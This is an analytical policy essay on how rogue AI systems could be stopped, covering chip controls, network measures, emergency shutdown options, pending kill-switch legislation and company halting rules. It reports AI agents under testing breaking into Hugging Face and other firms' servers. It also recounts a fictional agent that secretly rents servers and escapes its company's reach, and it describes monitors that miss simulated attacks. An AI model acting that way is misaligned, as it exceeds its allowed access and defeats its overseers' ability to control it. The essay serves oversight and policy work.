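Versions of licensing controls built into chips already exist, Axios reports, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025 and put these controls in their lowest category of readiness. Countries would also have to agree to include the controls in every cutting-edge chip, and chips already sold without them would keep working. The licensing system would be an attractive target, since an attacker who blocked renewals could switch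 off chips used by hospitals and banks along with those running the rogue system.

Internet providers can block the addresses of known copies and look for suspicious transfers of data. Barnett suggests checking transfers to catch people who secretly train a model across several sites, but admits that competent adversaries might evade the checks. Such checks would probably work less well against a finished model, because a single one-terabyte transfer is normal for a data centre and the model may send little except text afterwards.

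Freezing an agent's money takes less effort than searching the internet for the agent. Qu and colleagues want the law to let authorities freeze or seize the funds of self-supporting agents, but they note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet within the payment network. A freeze therefore works only when the agent uses a company that can be ordered to block it, such as an exchange or an issuer of digital dollars. It also wouldn't affect a copy whose owner was willing to pay its bills.

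### Defending the target

Organisations can defend themselves against an AI system whoever made it, as Hugging Face did in July before it knew whose agents were attacking it. The online essay *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that this is the great advantage of defending targets. Good enough defences would work against a misaligned AI, a criminal's AI and a hostile state's AI, and would make even freely available weights much less dangerous.

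Administrators defeated Morris's worm by repairing their own computers, which is a good precedent, but that worm used a fixed set of weaknesses. A capable agent could look for new ones, and it needs to find only one organisation that has fallen behind. Good defences are also expensive, because every hospital, bank and power company has to maintain its own, and somebody would have to pay for the organisations that can't afford to.

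Defending the target also leaves the attacker running and able to attack somewhere else. If the attacker is an uncontrolled copy, there might be no developer who can shut it down, so the defences would have to hold indefinitely.

### Emergency options

For the worst case, people sometimes propose shutting down the internet or destroying electronics across whole continents. Vermeer (2025) examined several of these ideas in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The study covers only measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people often propose such options without asking whether they would work or do more harm than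 good.

| Option | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | 50 to 100 explosions to expose the contiguous United States to a strong pulse | Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody knows how much equipment it would destroy |
| Withdrawing the routes that carry internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, many of them outside the United States | A capable AI might set up other routes |
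| Shutting down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting undersea cables and the places where networks meet | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites and private links would still carry some traffic |
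| Releasing software to hunt the AI or use up its computing power | Programs that nobody has yet built | People might lose control of these programs too |

An electromagnetic pulse damages equipment by creating sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the computers inside these buildings. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse, and they would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. After such an attack, an AI with protected hardware or backup copies might be in a better position than the people trying to fight it.

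Shutting down the internet would do enormous economic damage and could disrupt the power, transport and emergency services that depend on it. Even if the shutdown succeeded, the copies would still be running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

Shutting down only part of the network might be more practical. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. That could slow an AI that needed to move large files between continents, but it would do much less to copies already in place that could work separately.

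When the authorities know where a system is running, Vermeer thinks cutting the power to that data centre or region is better than a nuclear pulse. For a system that has spread worldwide, Vermeer finds no reliable technical answer and urges governments to plan together before a crisis. Other nuclear powers would need to know in advance what a pulse was for, because it would otherwise look like the start of a nuclear war.

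## Who can order a developer to stop a system

If a developer can reach every running copy of a system but does not want to stop them, someone else needs the authority to force it to. In early December 2026, no American official had a power written for that purpose. The federal government has used export controls instead. The European Union has its own power over models sold there, and Congress and California are considering new powers.

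### Powers that exist now

Export controls let the US Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. In June the department used them to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it could send another American developer a similar order. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules about when to use it or what standard the government has to meet.

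Courts offer companies limited protection from these orders. A company cannot use the usual procedure for asking a judge to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable if the decision was made under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls. It can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

Export controls are also poorly suited to emergencies, because they govern who may receive a technology, not whether it runs. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the June order and kept both models running for Americans. Complying that way would not stop an agent that had escaped its operators. An order like this might not affect a model used only internally by American staff, and the rules generally don't cover software that anyone can already download.

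Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office handles these requests and may first hold talks with the provider. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

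The power applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but it only covers the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere. The AI Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had no authority over the models that attacked Hugging Face. The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

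California, where several of the largest developers are based, can demand information from developers but cannot order them to stop a system. Its current law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The text passed by the California Legislature also requires them to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before the public does. An Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft noted that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not be required to have that ability.

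Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that if a developer refused to cooperate, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the electricity quickly, even for a moderately dangerous system on known machines. The realistic route would be a court order. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not shut it down anyway, because backup generators and batteries can take over. The paper cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running.

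### California tries again

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. They would have needed this ability before they started training a model, so the requirement would have covered models that never went on sale. It would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to weights that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

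Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, contrasts the tougher rules Newsom vetoed with the order he signed on September 18. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study a mandatory kill switch that an independent organisation would keep testing. It also asked them to consider whether companies should have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

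Recommendations issued on November 18 would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days.

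The shorter deadline could matter as much as the shutdown power. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident after agents took control of an internal server. If the incident had been reportable, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on July 7, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face, while a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, nine days after it. Officials would still have had to recognize the significance of an incident that OpenAI's leaders had not fully understood.

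None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on shutdown authority. Independent testing will take longer to arrange. Newsom's order gives the state until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

### What Congress is considering

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

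*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broad proposals under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

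Blocking a model's release is easier than stopping the model later, because users such as hospitals do not yet depend on it and the developer may still hold every copy. But requiring approval before release does little about a model used only inside the company, because the developer never asks to release it. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice such a model.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July, included an emergency shutdown authority and would have permanently overridden state laws. In the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi saw a danger in combining the two, because the states couldn't step in if the federal official in charge wasn't interested in enforcing the law. The revised bill drops the override, which would leave California free to act.

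### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed text on emergency shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the power to order a shutdown.

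| Part of the bill | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A company must be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down | How quickly it must be able to do so, and what "shut down" means |
| Milder steps | The Secretary must consider rules for slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to a backup | Whether the final rules will require these steps |
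| Reporting | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it | How officials would find out sooner |
| Emergency order | After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary can order action proportionate to the incident | When the order ends |
| Evidence | The company keeps the weights and operating records, tells users where practicable, and confirms that it has obeyed | Who may use the preserved weights, and for what |
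| Verification | The government checks compliance through audits, operating data, inspections or other forensic work | How soon it must check |
| Appeal | The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force | What evidence the Secretary must show the company |
| Court review | The company has 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit | How soon the court must rule |

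The Secretary has five days to answer an appeal, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that took its full 48 hours to appeal could spend a week offline before learning that it had lost. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for that answer before going to court, and a judge might pause the order, but arguing both points could take time.

The Secretary must give the company notice and offer it a hearing before imposing the daily fines of up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which thezvi expects to matter more to a large developer than the fines.

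The bill covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, that is about 14,000 GPUs running for 100 days. SB 1047 also used a $100 million threshold, and Newsom's objection to it applies here too. A fixed sum will also cover less over time. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold in a year. At that rate, a model that takes $250 million of computing today could be matched next year for $83 million, and the new model would be just as dangerous but outside the definition. The bill tries to deal with this by having the Secretary update the definitions of covered technology and covered companies every year.

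The bill covers a company only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company doesn't have to be the developer, so the bill could cover Amazon, which runs copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, if Amazon earned enough from them.

The revenue test may exclude new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for Fable 5 when the government wanted the model withdrawn. If "such technology" means all of a company's covered systems together, revenue from older models would count. Thezvi reads the test as applying to each model separately, expects Congress to fix this, and points out that a model's first day is the most dangerous.

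Four kinds of event would allow the Secretary to issue an emergency order:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

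The last of these has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish a task sooner. The requirement that an order be proportionate should rule out shutting down a major model over that, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

### Would it have worked in 2026?

In a press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the government's trouble with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's text fits neither case well. It is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain part of the mismatch.

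Each of the four kinds of event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test, so on the simplest reading the Secretary could not have issued an order to OpenAI.

The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment. Once the agents reached another company's servers, nobody was controlling their environment, and breaking into Hugging Face was never part of the test. A court might find this persuasive, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled, so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead.

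The exclusion is sensible in one respect, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it and would do so less if every alarming result could lead to a federal shutdown. But as written, it could exclude most of the year's known intrusions, since Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models also broke into companies during tests. The Secretary couldn't fix this in the annual update, which can't change the definition of an incident. Congress could instead limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

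The other obstacle is that the models OpenAI shut down after the attack were internal-only. If a company is covered only for the models it offers to outsiders, OpenAI wasn't covered for these. If selling any covered system is enough, OpenAI was covered because of its public models, and its duties could extend to its internal ones. Under either reading, a laboratory that kept all its models private and sold nothing would not be covered. The Secretary could resolve both problems by changing the definition of a covered company.

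The bill fits the Fable 5 case poorly for a different reason. It requires an incident to have occurred, whereas the government was trying to prevent misuse. Fable 5 had not pursued a goal of its own or resisted a shutdown, and the Amazon researchers' work on its filters may count as structured testing. Officials would probably have had to use export controls again. The argument for an order would be stronger if a criminal had used Fable 5 to cause $100 million of damage, since the developer would not have intended it.

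The bill mostly doesn't cover open-weight developers, because offering a file for download is not obviously similar to running a hosted service, and the developer may earn little from the model directly. Thezvi thinks this favours open models because nobody can shut them down. However, when updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available. A future rule could include published models and give their developers a duty they couldn't carry out. That would in practice ban publishing the most expensive models.

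The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, and it lets the Secretary investigate abroad where other laws allow. It measures the cost of training at American prices, even for training done abroad. But US courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless it clearly provides otherwise, and a company with no American staff or assets could ignore the fines. The Secretary might have more success with an American cloud company that hosts the foreign model and is large enough to be covered by the bill.

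A foreign developer's own government would usually be better placed to stop the system's other copies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds signs that the Chinese authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously, which makes cooperation more plausible in an emergency that threatens both countries. Cooperation would be less likely if the Chinese government were using the system itself.

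The bill requires a company to be able to shut down its covered technology and makes no exception for copies inside a customer's network. Taken literally, it might require Anthropic to keep a switch for shutting down the Pentagon's copies of Claude, which is what the Department of War said it feared. The rules would have to specify whether a switch held by the customer is enough.

### Should the government hold the switch?

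The case for giving the government power to stop a system is strongest when the company has a reason not to stop it, because the people most at risk have no say in the company's decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that the government should set binding standards because AI companies cannot be trusted to make their own rules. In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that the law should establish who can order a system stopped before a crisis occurs.

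Supporters also think a reliable switch would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects companies that can shut down their agents to win customers from those that can't. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. These are good arguments for having a switch, but they don't establish that a cabinet secretary should control it.

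Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official and lists the events that justify an order, but it doesn't define "shut down" or set a minimum level of harm for a loss of control to justify an order.

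Officials who must act quickly are more likely to order a shutdown by mistake. Suppose a week without a major model costs the economy $500 million, and stopping it in time would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. An official who compared only these sums would order a shutdown whenever the chance of disaster was above 0.5 percent. At that threshold, 199 out of 200 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Customers would soon stop relying on a service that was shut down so often, and officials might become reluctant to use the power when it mattered. Slowing the model or disabling one ability would cost less, so officials could take those steps on weaker evidence and order a full shutdown only on stronger evidence.

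The AI Kill Switch Act allows such milder steps. It requires the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but doesn't repeat that requirement for an emergency order. A hospital that used the model for its records would therefore depend on someone having planned for it beforehand. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, which might be as narrow as blocking one address or disconnecting one chip.

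Some critics believe a compulsory kill switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that it would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns of a threat to critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, with spare keys for its own agencies. Researchers soon found a flaw, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

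The comparison is only partly fair. The bill leaves the switch with the company and gives officials the right to demand its use, so the government would have no access of its own for an attacker to steal. A company that hosts its model already has some way to turn it off, as Anthropic showed in June. The warning is more persuasive for copies inside a power company's or an army's network, where a remote switch would give attackers a new target.

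Political misuse is a serious concern, because Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security, and an administration that wanted to hurt a company could search the company's records for a minor loss-of-control incident. The consultation, the report to Congress and the court review would make such misuse harder than it is under export controls. But the bill doesn't change export controls, so officials who expected to lose in court could use those instead.

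An expiry date would give better protection. If a shutdown order lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it, the government could still act within hours, but it would soon have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration. California's proposal instead lets the state step in only after the company has refused to act. This would prevent needless orders to willing developers, though officials would lose time if a company kept promising to fix the problem.

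Free speech is another ground for challenging a shutdown. People use AI models to write and find information, so withdrawing one restricts what they can say and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of federal appeals judges held in 1999 that export licensing for encryption code unlawfully restrained speech, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Model weights are harder to defend as speech, because no person writes them or can read them as a message. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

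The government could defend itself well against a free-speech challenge if it ordered a developer to stop an agent that was breaking into hospital computer systems, because the order would target the agent's actions rather than any opinion. It would be much harder to defend taking down a popular chatbot after the chatbot had criticised the president. Courts would ask whether a narrower measure would have worked, which is another reason to write steps milder than a shutdown into law.

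Developers disagree about how much power the government should have. Anthropic said in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated in October would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Officials inevitably lose some discretion if a law replaces open-ended export controls with fixed procedures. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how quickly the procedures allow officials to act.

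Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision. An official with undisputed authority would still need to find out where the system was running, which company could stop it there, and who at that company could be reached at night.

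## Whether the company will carry out a stop

An official can order a shutdown, but someone at the developer or its cloud partner has to carry it out. In many emergencies no official will know about the problem yet, and the company's staff will have to decide whether to stop the model. Their decision will depend largely on who has the authority to stop it and how much proof that person needs first.

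### Who can stop a model

The engineers and security staff on call can act fastest. They can end a test run or cancel an agent's credentials within minutes, but they would normally need a senior leader's approval to withdraw a product that millions of people use. Senior leaders also decide whether to train or release a model, often after advice from a safety committee. The board of directors oversees those leaders and can dismiss the chief executive.

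At OpenAI these responsibilities weren't clear enough in July. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense for more people to be able to stop a run than to restart it, because staff can usually undo a needless stop within hours, while a mistaken restart might let an attack continue.

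Most of what companies publish is about slower decisions. In a frontier safety policy, a developer explains how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's entry on halting comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies. Its entry on who decides comes from the February 2025 version of the framework.

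| Company | Who decides, and who oversees them | What the policy says about halting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior leaders decide, advised by a Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the board oversees them. | A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development too. |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. | The company will delay development and release in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. |
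| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, approve the response to a dangerous capability. | The policy has conditions for halting both release and development. |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer and the chief executive make the final decision, but the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, usually hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the underlying risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

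The trust can also demand an outside review, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which may be soon enough for a decision about the next model but is too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone. The policy sets no deadline for pausing such an agent.

### Looser promises

All three companies have softened their original promises about halting. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that still rated Critical after safeguards were added, until further work lowered the rating. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it doesn't specify which ones.

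That gap became important in 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI later put Astra on sale with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, so the company is changing its rules just as a model has reached their highest level.

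In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold or take other precautions. In the February 2025 version, the company said only that its response might include a hold.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

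Both remaining promises concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model could therefore be extremely good at hacking without either promise applying to it.

Under the first promise, Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This may not happen often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the second promise, Anthropic will delay until its precautions match its competitors', but only if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. If even one can't, the promise no longer requires Anthropic to delay.

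Anthropic reasons that if a careful company pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, credit Anthropic with being honest about the limits on what it can do alone, but worry that others may use its decision as an excuse. thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has replaced firm commitments with arguments that only have to seem reasonable to Anthropic. Some outsiders had understood from Anthropic's staff that the old policy would bind the company when pausing became inconvenient.

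Anthropic's argument applies much better to a long pause in development than to an emergency. If a company's agents are breaking into other people's computers, a rival's progress doesn't make those agents less dangerous. No company has claimed otherwise, but the policies would be more useful if they included a promise to stop immediately in that case, whatever competitors were doing.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives some of these promises legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

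### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Since the July attack, OpenAI has had a much more specific rule for emergencies. Its monitoring software pages researchers and security engineers when a model appears to be doing something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Fortune (2026) reports that the software is designed to send its alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection. Stopping it should then be quick. OpenAI described its current safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says that research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work stops automatically if monitoring finds that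 a model in training has reached the internet.

Pausing the agents within an hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage in July, when they took about 13 hours to gain administrator access to Hugging Face's servers. When OpenAI noticed the attack on its own systems on July 19, the rule would have required a pause about five hours before the first runs ended. If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, the rule would have made them pause the agents most of a day before it happened.

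Both estimates assume that responders would have recognised the alert as genuine. On June 27, the staff on duty largely understood an alert but still let the evaluation continue. They could have done the same under the new rule if they had thought the scanning was part of the test, or if the software had not ranked the alert among the most severe.

Even so, the rule changes who has to prove their case. Normally an engineer who wants to stop a run has to persuade colleagues that it is dangerous, often with incomplete evidence. Under OpenAI's rule, an engineer who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* illustrates the usual approach with a short story in which engineers ask a company's board to shut down an agent that has been secretly renting servers. The board gives them 24 hours to find better evidence. The agent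 notices the investigation and uses the time to move out of the company's reach.

The new approach leads to more needless pauses. Suppose a company receives 100 severe alerts a year, of which 5 are genuine, and its staff can settle four-fifths of each kind within half an hour. They confirm 4 attacks and dismiss 76 false alarms, which leaves 20 unsettled alerts, one of them genuine. If the company pauses for every unsettled alert, it catches an attack it would have missed by carrying on, but 19 of those 20 pauses are needless.

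At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, a run on 10,000 GPUs costs $30,000 an hour. If each pause lasts four hours, the 19 needless ones waste about $2.3 million. The company may be able to reduce that waste by using the idle chips for something else. Even the full amount is worth paying if the missed attack would have done as much damage as the one on Hugging Face threatened to do.

For a public model, the same rule would be far more disruptive, since every false alarm would interrupt customers' work. Pausing only the agent or account involved would be better. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft unit that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a whole company's account.

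False alarms also wear responders down. After seeing 19 needless pauses out of 20, they might start dismissing alerts they don't understand. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone. This would avoid the problem of tired responders, but it would also remove the person who might notice a mistake by the software.

The rule does nothing when the monitoring misses an attack. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, against 40 simulated attacks, running each test ten times. It caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, according to Axios. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's new system needs roughly 20 percent extra, according to The Next Web's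 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which should make it harder for a team in a hurry to leave it out.

In September OpenAI proposed a similar approach to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. A company that followed this strictly would stop a run whenever its staff couldn't explain why it was safe to continue. OpenAI says it is working towards a full safety case, and admits that the standards used in aviation and nuclear power will be hard to match.

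### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

A board may be unable to use its legal power to stop something. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, so the directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted for it were leaving the board.

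Second Thoughts presents what happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as a preview of what would happen if someone tried to stop a dangerous AI system. Senior employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. The directors had reportedly acted quickly and in secret because they feared that one of them would change their mind. As a result, they had not prepared an explanation or won over the people whose support they needed.

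A reader of the essay objected that it had the lesson backwards, because employees and the public turned against the directors only when it became clear that the directors had no good reason for firing Altman. The objection is fair, since the dispute seems to have been about whether the board could trust and control Altman, not about a dangerous model. Directors who could show that an agent was attacking hospitals would have a much easier time winning support. But they might face similar opposition if their evidence was incomplete, or if they couldn't publish it without helping attackers.

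OpenAI has since reorganised, in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors of the business. The company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model. The committee can therefore block a dangerous product without trying to remove a popular chief executive, but it would still need enough people inside the company to follow its decision.

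### What the companies have stopped

The record for 2026 is better than the 2023 episode might suggest. As the table shows, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work at considerable expense.

| Who stopped, and when | What the company stopped | Did customers lose a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | All public access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI, July | Work on the internal-only models behind the Hugging Face attack, whose weights it locked away | No |
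| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. | No |
| Anthropic, announced November | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one model | No, but some launches came later |
| Anthropic, announced November | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | No |

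The government ordered the only stop that took a product away from customers, after Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic had reasonable doubts about the evidence in that case, but the other cases don't show much about whether a company would withdraw a successful product without being ordered to.

In 2016, Microsoft shut down Tay, an experimental chatbot, 16 hours after its release, after users had taught it to make offensive remarks. A week later, the company accidentally switched it back on. Tay earned nothing and no business depended on it, so shutting it down was an easy decision.

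OpenAI's August pause covered only one kind of training for models intended for release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The company had already restricted tests in which its most capable models could run code or use outside tools, and that restriction dealt more directly with the cause of the attack.

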